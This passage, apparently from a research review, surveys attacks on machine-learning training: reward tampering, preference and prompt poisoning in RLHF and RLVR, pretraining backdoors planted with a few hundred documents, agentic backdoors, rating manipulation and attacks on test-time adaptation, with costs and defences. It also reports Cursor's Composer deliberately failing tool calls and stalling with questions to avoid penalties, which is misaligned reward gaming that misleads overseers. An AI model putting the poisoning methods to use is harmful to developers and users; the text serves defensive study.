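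Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that a Beijing court had accepted the case, but this does not establish that the claims are true. Even if they are, disrupted training could mean that jobs crashed or that they finished with worse models, and only the second would resemble the attacks described above. It is also unclear how ByteDance discovered the alleged tampering. If the account is correct, the intern already had access through the project and did not need the elaborate intrusion proposed in the 2022 paper.

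Researchers often cite other incidents as precedents. Vyas and colleagues mention a flaw that let attackers take over abandoned names on Hugging Face, a backdoor in the general-purpose compression tool XZ Utils, and the torchtriton package. Rahaman and colleagues add a malicious release of LiteLLM, a library that connects other programs to language models. These incidents make it more plausible that hostile code could reach a training system, but none is a known case of an attacker altering a model's learning.

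This gap has two possible explanations. Attackers may have had little reason to interfere with training, because stolen files and passwords are immediately useful to a criminal, while a slightly worse model usually isn't. Or some may have interfered without anyone noticing, since a stolen password eventually gets used but a model that is two points less accurate may never raise suspicion. The public record is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

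### Rewards and environments for language models

Developers now use RL to train language models, which are a much more important target for reward attacks than meta-RL. How an attacker might interfere depends on where the rewards come from. In RL from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

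An attacker who reverses some of the comparisons will distort the reward model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) works out how each reversed comparison shifts the reward model's gradient. But the effect on the finished language model also depends on the RL algorithm and how strongly the developer restricts changes to the model, so the calculation doesn't guarantee how the finished model will behave.

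In RL with verifiable rewards, a program called a grader checks each answer against fixed rules, for example to see whether a mathematical solution is correct. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several answers to the same prompt, grades them, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that an attacker can't compromise GRPO by poisoning preference data, provided that one trusted organisation runs the training, because GRPO doesn't use preference data.

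In *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), the attacker poisons the prompts but not the grader. Two hundred poisoned prompts were enough to plant a backdoor that undermines the model's safety training, regardless of the dataset's size, and they had almost no effect on the model's performance during training. A developer who collects prompts from outside sources could therefore be exposed even if the grader scores every answer correctly.

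A grader can also judge an answer correctly but miss harmful material elsewhere in the text. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies projects that spread GRPO training across computers belonging to different people. A malicious participant submits a correct answer but puts harmful material in the reasoning before it. The submission scores highly because the grader mainly checks the format and the final answer. GRPO applies that score to every word, so it reinforces the harmful material along with the rest. This attack depends on untrusted participants, whom a company training on its own computers would not have.

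None of these attacks changes the grader's code, but simple arithmetic suggests that doing so would be effective. Suppose GRPO generates eight answers to a prompt, and the two correct ones receive a reward of 1 and the others 0. In its usual form, GRPO rescales the rewards in each group to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the correct answers get about 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. As in ordinary RL, this cancels the effect of multiplying every reward by the same positive number, but it does not cancel the effect of a single false pass. If the grader accepts one wrong answer, that answer's rescaled reward rises from −0.58 to 1.29, the same as for each correct answer, and the model learns to imitate it.

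An attacker can also compromise training through the environment in which a model acts. Developers often train agents that browse the web or use software by recording a more capable "teacher" agent and fine-tuning on its demonstrations. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) considers an attacker who controls a web page or tool that the teacher uses. The attacker uses it to make the teacher behave badly, and the developer unknowingly adds the recording to the training data. In the experiment, the attacker tampered with 5 per cent of the teacher's sessions, which produced 200 poisoned demonstrations out of 4,000. This is data poisoning rather than a reward attack, because the student model learns from the demonstrations and not from rewards. The attacker only needs to control a page that the teacher is likely to visit, and doesn't need a malicious package or access to the developer's computers.

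## Poisoned documents in public training data

Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of text, most of it copied from the web. In this stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Later stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant that answers questions and refuses harmful requests. Because anyone can publish on the web, an attacker can influence pretraining by publishing text that the developer then collects, without malware or an accomplice.

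### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently. The other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained on half or double that amount.

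The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each began with a short piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and a long run of random tokens. They intended the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

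The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity after the trigger by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so the 250 contained 420,000 in total.

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | 420,000 |
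| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| One poisoned token in every | 29,000 | 619,000 |

Testing only three doses can't show that the required number of documents is constant across model sizes. If it had risen from 110 for the smallest model to 240 for the largest, the results would have looked much the same. The learning curves in Anthropic's own account of the study are better evidence, because they plot perplexity against the number of poisoned documents each model had been trained on so far. The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, began to produce gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and the two largest after about 100 to 125. They therefore needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, and possibly fewer.

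According to the study, larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. The choice of trigger probably helps too. It hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so additional clean text does little to make the model unlearn what comes after it. If that is right, the result may not apply to false claims about common subjects, where accurate documents contradict the poisoned ones.

Smaller experiments in the same study gave similar results. The researchers continued training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1 or 5 per cent of the data. When the researchers fine-tuned a finished chat model, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

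### What a constant number does to the attacker's cost

The next table compares the constant number with two percentage rules: the share that was enough for the smallest model and the 0.1 per cent used in earlier pretraining experiments. All figures assume documents of 1,680 tokens.

| Training tokens | Constant number | 0.0035% of the data | 0.1% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 250 | 250 | 7,100 |
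| 260 billion | 250 | 5,400 | 155,000 |
| 10 trillion | 250, if the pattern holds | 208,000 | 6 million |

If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, developers become safer as they collect more. If a constant number of documents is enough, the attacker's work stays the same as the dataset grows, while the developer has more text to inspect and collects it from more places where an attacker could publish. One person could produce 250 documents, but six million would take an organisation. However, the dataset in the last row is almost 40 times the size of the largest in the experiments, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models.

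Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting a developer to select a poisoned page at all, rather than the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee that a developer would include one page could just make that page longer.

### Getting documents into a dataset

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker can be nearly certain of getting poisoned data into a training set. One uses expired domain names. Many large image datasets are only lists of captions and web addresses, from which each developer downloads the pictures, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy one and put a different picture at the old address.

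Carlini and colleagues found that, at 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of each dataset they studied by spending $60 a year on domains. In LAION-400M, which has about 408 million captioned images, that is about 41,000 images. They also trained a model on their own copy of LAION-400M, in which they had replaced only 1,000 images, all from domains an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. The model gave a chosen image the attacker's label 60 per cent of the time. For each dataset, they also bought a few expired domains, served no images from them, and over six months counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

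The other method exploits the fact that developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia. Wikipedia made these twice a month and went through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article shortly before its turn, and the edit would stay in the snapshot even though volunteers often remove vandalism from the site within minutes. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English articles this way, but acknowledged that account bans and limits on the rate of editing would probably keep a real attacker below that figure.

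In response to the expired-domain attack, the maintainers of six datasets began to publish a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of every image. Carlini and colleagues added an option to check these hashes to img2dataset, the most widely used download program. But the check also rejects images that a website has merely resized or compressed. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million images were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their hashes. A developer who enforced the check would lose most of the dataset, which may be why three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes. The researchers also looked for signs that anyone had already used the attack on two of the datasets and found none.

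Hashes can't help when the text was already misleading when it was first published. The attacker's remaining obstacle is the developer's processing, which discards most of what a crawler collects. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much planted text would get through if the attacker posted it as comments under web pages. They used stored copies of pages and posted nothing on real sites. They replaced the existing comments with questions and answers of about 38 words, then processed the pages with the tools behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

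| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

At that rate, getting 250 comments into the dataset would take about 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages and consider this feasible with automated posting. The calculation counts every page in the crawl as an attempt, including the 97 per cent on which they found no comments. An attacker who skipped those pages would need only about 6,300 comments. But the calculation also assumes that no moderator or spam filter removes anything, so, as Graf and colleagues acknowledge, it may overestimate the opportunity. Other developers' filters may be stricter or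 looser than Dolma 3's.

The two studies together do not show that 250 comments can plant a backdoor, because the documents in the 2025 study were many times longer than these comments and consisted mostly of nonsense, which a quality filter is more likely to reject. Graf and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer has a model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed the gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived. An attacker who wants to spread a believable falsehood may therefore get past the filters more easily than one who wants to break the model.

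### False medical claims

A patient may not notice when a model gives a fluent but mistaken answer, whereas gibberish is easy to spot. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues at NYU Langone examined whether medical models trained indiscriminately on web text are vulnerable to deliberate misinformation. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes how they simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset.

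*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical language models, reports that when misinformation made up 0.001 per cent of the training data, harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8 per cent. The models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a developer who relied on those scores would have had no warning. The team also built a checker that compared answers with a structured database of medical knowledge. It caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful answers, and about one in five of its alarms was false.

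This attack uses no trigger, so its effects aren't limited to people who type a particular phrase. Its poisoned text also had to compete with honest medical writing, which makes it a harder test than the gibberish backdoor. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.001 per cent would be about 1,550 documents of the length used in the 2025 backdoor study, or six times as many as that attack needed. But the increase is modest, and because it comes from adversarial prompts, it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary patient would be misled.

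An attacker may be able to make a medical chatbot give bad advice without poisoning its training data. Many such chatbots look up documents while they answer, and an attacker can hide instructions in a page or clinical note that the chatbot will read. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes this risk as often more pressing than data poisoning for tools already in use.

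### Whether the behaviour survives later training

The 2025 backdoor study did not test its models after realistic post-training, but it found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Two 2026 papers applied post-training to poisoned models and reported conflicting results.

Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. The table shows how many percentage points the poisoned text added to the models' preference for the favoured company when it made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data.

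| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Fine-tuning removed more of the bias in the larger models. Each score is based on only 20 test questions per pair of companies, so the last two figures could easily be noise around zero.

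Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a more dangerous behaviour. They built agents that run commands on a user's computer, with a backdoor that makes the agent take a harmful action there. The poison again made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. Post-training was clean and had three stages, the last being RL on command-line tasks. The next table shows, for each of two kinds of trigger, the share of prompts on which the finished agent attempted the harmful action at least once in 32 tries.

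| Parameters | Trigger that some users' own requests contain | Trigger the attacker must place where the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Here the larger models kept more of the poisoned behaviour. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never took the harmful action, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tasks.

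The two papers' results may differ because post-training can correct a preference more easily than a backdoor. A preference for Boeing can affect any conversation about aircraft, so clean conversations may pull the model back towards neutral answers. A backdoor stays inactive in clean training because the trigger is absent, so nothing in that training opposes it. The form of the poison also mattered. When Hu and colleagues wrote their documents as sample conversations instead of ordinary prose, the success rate with the more effective trigger fell from 92.7 to 3.2 per cent. Graf and colleagues used questions and answers throughout.

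In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the data took about 500,000 documents, so the results don't show that a few hundred can produce a harmful agent. They tried smaller numbers on the largest model, but only in single training runs and with the less effective trigger.

| Poisoned documents | Prompts with at least one harmful action in 32 tries |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | 20.0% |
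| 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 1.4% |

The attack rarely worked, even with ten times as many documents as the gibberish backdoor needed, though an attacker with many targets might still be satisfied with a success rate of 1.4 per cent. The 92 per cent success rate and the attack's survival at low doses appear in the same sentence of the paper's abstract, but they come from different triggers.

Hu and colleagues trained all three model sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, so their experiment doesn't test whether extra clean data would dilute the poison in a larger model. They expect commercial models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from three small models, and the fading preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiments are a reason for caution. No published pretraining experiment of this kind appears to have used a model with more than 13 billion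 parameters. Many developers now also add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives extra weight to high-quality text, and its effect on planted behaviour is unknown.

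## Systems that keep learning from their users

A system that keeps training after its release collects data from its users, so anyone with an account can supply some. The delivery robot's customers do so when they rate their deliveries. Someone who plants text on the web, by contrast, can't be sure that a developer will collect it.

How quickly a user can influence the model depends on the design.

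| Design | What the user supplies | When it affects the model |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | Ratings, such as an upvote or a "not spam" report | At the next retraining, perhaps months later |
| Frequent RL | Behaviour, such as accepting or rejecting a suggestion | Within hours |
| Test-time adaptation | The inputs themselves | Immediately, because the model adjusts to each batch before answering |

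### Spammers and Gmail

Attackers have tried to manipulate at least one learning system that millions of people rely on. Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users' reports, and Bursztein (2018), who worked at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but doesn't say whether any of them worked.

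Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data a small group of users or IP addresses can supply. He also suggests running each new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic to see how much has changed, and keeping a curated set of attacks and normal content that every new version must classify correctly before release.

The two checks on the finished classifier work best against broad damage. A spammer who made the filter accept most spam would change its results obviously, but making it accept mail from a single new domain might change very few of them. A limit on each user's share hampers both kinds of attack, although an attacker can get round it by using more accounts. Bursztein reports that rate limits across the industry have helped create a busy black market in accounts and IP addresses.

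### Planting falsehoods with upvotes

Chatbot users can usually rate an answer but can't write it. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can still influence what the model learns. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give a true answer for one result and a false one for the other. The attacker then upvotes the answer if it is false or downvotes it if it is true, and waits for the developer to train on the ratings.

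Simple algebra shows why a coin flip is useful. Suppose the model can give only these two answers and gives the false one with probability p. An upvote raises the score behind that answer by an amount proportional to 1 − p, because there is little to learn from an answer the model was almost certain to give. The false answer appears with probability p, so the average effect of upvotes per prompt is proportional to

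p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. With a fair coin, each prompt is therefore about 25 times as useful to the attacker as a prompt that almost always or almost never produces the falsehood.

Hillel and colleagues simulated the ratings and didn't attack a live product. In the main experiments they trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters, on a mix of 200 poisoned examples and 1,800 ordinary ones. The training method, KTO, uses individual upvotes and downvotes. The next table shows how the model behaved afterwards when nobody mentioned a coin.

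| What the attacker planted | Chose the poisoned option out of two | Gave the poisoned answer to an open question |
|---|---|---|
| An imaginary animal, using the coin flip alone | 51% | Little or no effect |
| An imaginary animal, using the coin flip followed by a question about it | 65% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 81% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false option 5 per cent of the time for the imaginary animal and 34 per cent for the financial news. The attack clearly changed its choices between two given statements. But people usually ask a chatbot open questions, and the false facts mostly did not appear in its answers to those, even when 2,000 of the 5,000 examples were poisoned. They appeared in 16 per cent of answers in a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, but few attackers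 could supply half of a popular product's ratings.

The result for insecure code is more worrying because it appeared in answers to open-ended requests. The attack taught the model to write programs that skip checking a website's security certificate, which would let an intruder intercept the connection. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model towards something it already knows how to do than to make it contradict what it knows. The 53 per cent in the multiple-choice test is weak evidence by itself, since guessing between two options would give 50 per cent.

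As with poisoned web documents, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. For the financial news, 100 examples had a statistically significant effect, and the model chose the falsehood 73 per cent of the time even with 10,000 ordinary ones. If a developer accepted at most five ratings from each account, an attacker would need 20 accounts to supply 100. But a popular chatbot may collect far more than 10,000 ratings, and no experiment here shows that 100 poisoned ones would still be enough.

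The training method also matters. With DPO, a common alternative to KTO that compares pairs of answers, the paper reports 11 per cent for the multiple-choice test and 5 per cent for open questions. It calls these effects comparable to those of KTO, but they are much smaller. They still show that the weakness isn't confined to one method.

A developer who tested only general ability would have missed the attack. In the imaginary-animal experiments, the model's score on a short test of knowledge across many subjects stayed at around 60 per cent. The prompts would be easier to spot, because few honest users repeatedly ask a chatbot to flip a coin and recite one of two statements. However, an attacker could vary the wording.

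The exposure of commercial chatbots is harder to judge. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 post on sycophancy in GPT-4o as evidence that providers update their models with user feedback. They also tried the coin-flip prompt on GPT-5, which gave the poisoned answer 43 per cent of the time. A much stronger model will therefore produce the text that the attacker wants to upvote, but the test does not show how OpenAI's filters would treat the rating or how training would change the model.

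### Products that learn within hours

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has described two products that learn from users much faster than this. Its Tab model suggests the next change as a programmer types and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025) says in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the company releases a new version, collects users' reactions and starts the next training step, all within two hours. He calls this approach unusual and says most other providers of language models use fixed datasets or paid raters.

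In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show suggestions that it estimates users have at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting. The real reward is more complicated. The model trained this way made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

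The formula gives a rough estimate of how many acceptances a group of malicious users would need. Suppose honest users accept a bad suggestion 5 per cent of the time and the attackers always accept it. If honest users see it 100 times, the attackers need 27 acceptances to lift the overall rate above 25 per cent. If honest users see it a million times, the attackers need about 267,000. An attack on a little-used software library would thus take far fewer accounts than an attack on everyday code. But the learning signal is noisy, and the effect of 27 acceptances could easily be lost among millions of other reactions. Nobody appears to have demonstrated such an attack.

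Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Each cycle turns billions of tokens from users' sessions into rewards. In a comparison on live users, the new version's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

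The post also describes two cases in which the model exploited its reward without an attacker's help. Cursor had been discarding sessions in which Composer tried to use a tool incorrectly, such as a command for reading a file. Composer learned to make these errors deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting the errors as failures. In the other case, Composer began asking users questions to put off risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

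Before releasing a version, Cursor tests it on a set of programming tasks to make sure it hasn't become significantly worse. That check and the monitoring should catch a broad decline, deliberate or not. They are less likely to catch a flaw that appears only in code that uses one obscure library. Neither post discusses malicious users or a limit on how much one account can contribute.

The short update cycle helps defenders as well as attackers. If a group of users did teach the model a bad habit, honest users would start rejecting the results within hours and the next updates would counteract the habit, so the attackers might have to keep going to maintain it. This protection weakens when few honest users encounter the habit. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. If such a version learned from only 50 people, each would supply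 about 2 per cent of the signal.

### Changing somebody else's answer

Engineers use test-time adaptation when a model encounters conditions that differ from its training data, such as when a robot trained in clear weather drives into fog. The model adjusts itself to each batch of new pictures before labelling them, and it doesn't need user ratings or reactions to do so. If a batch contains pictures from several customers, one customer's pictures can affect the answers others receive.

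This can happen through batch normalisation, a step inside many image classifiers that rescales the numbers passing through the network:

z′ = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

Here z is a number the network has computed from a picture, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are parameters. An ordinary model uses fixed values of μ and σ from training. With test-time adaptation, the model calculates them from the current batch. Some methods also update γ and β to make the model more confident in its answers, and those changes carry over to later batches.

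Suppose five delivery companies share one service, and each sends it a picture. The service labels a picture "person" if its rescaled value is positive. Let γ be 1 and β be 0. The victim's picture has a value of 5, and the attacker can send either an ordinary picture or one designed to have an extreme value.

| Attacker's picture | Other values in the batch | Centre of the batch | Victim's rescaled value | Label |
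|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, value 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | Mean, 3 | 1.41 | Person |
| Designed, value 21 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | Mean, 7 | −0.28 | No person |
| Designed, value 21 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | Median, 4 | 0.13 | Person |

The victim's picture is the same in every row. In a larger batch, each malicious picture has less effect, but the attacker can compensate with more extreme values or more pictures. If m of the n pictures in a batch each have a value L above the honest mean, the batch mean rises by mL/n.

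Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) introduced the Distribution Invading Attack in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. The attack designs malicious pictures to exploit this effect across all of a network's layers. They used batches of 200 blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded pictures and tried to make the model give one benign picture a particular wrong label. The ranges below cover six adaptation methods.

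| Dataset | Malicious pictures in the batch | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 23–26% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 83–93% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 | 72–94% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 58–81% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 93–99% |

The attack could also worsen predictions across the whole batch. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious pictures raised the error rate on benign ones from 43–48 per cent to 70–79 per cent. A stealthier version on CIFAR-10-C still hit its target more than 75 per cent of the time and lowered accuracy on the other benign pictures by only about two percentage points.

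These results assume a powerful attacker who knows the model's current parameters and can see everyone else's pictures. Wu and colleagues give the example of a malicious insider. The main tests also put no limit on how the malicious pictures looked, so a person might have noticed them. When the changes were kept too small to see easily, the attack on ImageNet-C needed 32 malicious pictures to succeed almost every time.

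Wu and colleagues tried starting from models already trained on manipulated pictures. This cut the attack's success rate by about 80 per cent with eight malicious pictures, but with 32 the attack still worked more than 70 per cent of the time. They also blended the batch's mean and variance with the fixed values from training. When they gave the training values a weight of 0.6 and used the models trained on manipulated pictures, the success rate with 20 malicious pictures fell to about 20 per cent. At higher weights, the accuracy gained from adaptation began to fall.

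The last row of the worked example uses the defence from *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which replaces the mean with the median. *MedBN* proves that one malicious value can move a mean as far as the attacker likes, while the shift in a median stays bounded as long as most values are not malicious. The victim in the example gets the correct label only narrowly, because the extreme value still inflates σ. Park and colleagues tested a measure of spread that also resists extreme values, but found that it reduced accuracy too much.

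### Attackers who see only their own inputs

A customer of a shared service normally can't see other customers' pictures or the model's latest parameters. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore gave the attacker only the original model and the answers to its own queries. They measured the error rate on benign pictures from CIFAR-10-C at the heaviest level of degradation. In the results below, the malicious pictures were spread evenly over time.

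| Adaptation method | No attack | 2023 attack under these limits | Most damaging attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 45.2% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 18.3% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 19.1% |

Under these limits the 2023 attack did little harm except to TENT, which updates the model on every input without filtering. EATA skips inputs the model is unsure about, but this didn't stop the best attack. CoTTA and ROID average the model's parameters over time, and no attack of this kind raised their error by more than three points. When the malicious pictures arrived in bursts instead, the error of both methods rose by less than five points. Without adaptation the error rate was 43.8 per cent, so a company using CoTTA would have done much better to keep adapting under attack than to switch adaptation off.

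*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes a later attack that casts some doubt on that conclusion. The attacker again knows only the original model and can't see other users' inputs. The malicious pictures make the model mislabel pictures in the same batch that carry a trigger, such as a small patch. Somebody might put the patch on a gate, where the robot's camera would photograph it. The attack succeeded 79 to 96 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10-C and 88 to 97 per cent on ImageNet-C, depending on the trigger and the adaptation method.

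Using the median barely helped, since the attack still worked about 80 per cent of the time. CoTTA reduced the attack's success rate to about 13 per cent, but this rose to 41 per cent when the attacker also blurred, cropped or flipped the malicious pictures. That result applies to the trigger attack and doesn't overturn Su and colleagues' finding about general accuracy.

Nguyen and Nguyen measure stealth by how closely the model's answers resemble those it would give without an attack. The mix of labels stayed close to normal, so an operator who counted labels would probably see nothing unusual. Two other measures track the model's confidence and whether its answers stay the same when a picture is changed slightly. On these, the attack was about as conspicuous as a version not designed to be stealthy, so an operator who monitored them might have a better chance of noticing it.

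Malicious inputs can also spread between devices. In federated learning, many devices adapt their own copies of a model and periodically combine the changes. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) found that an attacker with only an approximate copy of the model could still lower accuracy in such a system, and that combining changes more often increased the damage.

All the attacks on test-time adaptation took place on benchmarks. No company appears to have said publicly that it adapts one image model to mixed batches from unrelated customers. A service could prevent these attacks within a batch by keeping each customer's pictures in separate batches. If the method updates the model's parameters, the service would also have to reset the model between customers. Some methods adapt to one picture at a time, so they need no shared batch, but Wu and colleagues say these usually perform worse.

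## What the cases have in common and how likely they are in practice

A chatbot user who rates answers dishonestly needs only an account, while an attacker who rewrites rewards needs access to someone else's training system. The table compares the six cases on access and six other points. Where a case includes several attacks, the cells give a range or the clearest example. The detector column lists only checks that researchers ran.

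| Case | What the attacker changes | Access needed | Knowledge needed | Computation | Largest system tested | Detector tried | Seen outside research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered rewards | A multiplier on every reward | A position between simulator and learner | The current policy and sampled experience | Low, because the attacker reuses the learner's records | Policy network with about 5,700 parameters | None | No known case |
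| Harmful data order | The order or selection of genuine examples | The code or storage that supplies the data | The training data; the model is optional | A small second model, and one loss per example per epoch | Standard image classifiers, such as VGG-16 | None beyond accuracy | No known case |
| Tampered random numbers | The noise behind certified answers | The random number generator | That the victim relies on such certificates | Almost none | Image classifier, on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures | Randomness tests; tests for Gaussian data | In encryption only |
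| Compromised software | Training code, gradients or finished parameters | A package, model or agent that the victim installs | Little in some versions | From minutes to the training of a whole agent | Image classifiers trained on ImageNet | Malware scanners; backdoor defences | Malicious packages, yes; altered learning, only alleged |
| Poisoned public documents | Text or pictures that developers collect | The ability to publish online | What developers are likely to collect | Little, to write or generate documents | Language model with 13 billion parameters | Dataset filters; a medical fact checker | No sign in two datasets checked |
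| Manipulated user feedback | Ratings, or inputs to a model that adapts | An account | From none to the original model | Little for ratings, more for designed pictures | Language model with 7 billion parameters | A general knowledge test; measures of the model's answers | Yes, false reports to Gmail |

The systems differ greatly in size. Li and colleagues used a policy network with two layers of 64 units, or about 5,700 parameters on Half-Cheetah. The largest poisoned language model had more than two million times as many. The narrow claim about meta-RL therefore has the least evidence that it holds at the scale of the systems people use.

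### Computation and access

Every attack in the table has a version that needs little computation, but some also need privileged access. The hard part of altering rewards, putting training data in a harmful order or tampering with random numbers is reaching a protected point in someone's training system. Publishing documents and rating answers need little such access.

An attacker with privileged access has more control over a model and can be sure that a change will reach it. Researchers who edited the parameters of trained game-playing agents could make them choose a particular move almost every time. Outsiders had narrower effects. With 250 documents, they could make a language model produce gibberish after one rare word, and false facts planted through ratings seldom appeared in answers to open questions.

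Attackers with less access or knowledge can sometimes compensate, but they need more computation or their attacks are less effective. An attacker who can't see the model has to train a second one to rank training examples. One attack on test-time adaptation was designed for an attacker who can see other customers' pictures. It did little harm to three of four methods when the attacker could see only the pictures they had submitted themselves.

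### Where meta-RL is in use

Li and colleagues cite one source for their statement about real-world applications, the survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020). The survey covers all kinds of meta-learning, and its section on meta-RL mostly describes benchmarks in which agents were trained to reach different positions, drive different simulated cars or play unfamiliar video game levels. It highlights one study that demonstrated meta-RL on a physical robot, but it mentions no product or service that relied on the method.

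The survey does describe more everyday uses, such as recognising a new accent or recommending products to a new customer, but these use meta-learning without RL. Li and colleagues may have assumed that meta-RL shared the wider success of meta-learning. Hospedales and colleagues also report that meta-RL methods struggled when the tasks differed widely, which would have discouraged companies from adopting them.

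A survey from 2020 can't show what companies use today, and companies seldom publish how they train their controllers. If meta-RL systems are in use, many could be vulnerable in principle. Li and colleagues expect their attack to work on other methods that learn from fresh experience, and Hospedales and colleagues note that most meta-RL methods learned this way. The attack would need modification to work on methods that reuse experience from an older policy.

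Ordinary RL is in use, including in language models and in the code editor that learns from its users within hours. But it lacks the inner adaptation step that Li and colleagues' main attack exploits. Only their outer attack carries over, and they call it "rather trivial" because multiplying the rewards by −1 is enough. An intruder who could change the rewards of such a system would not need their method for finding δ.

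### What outsiders can reach

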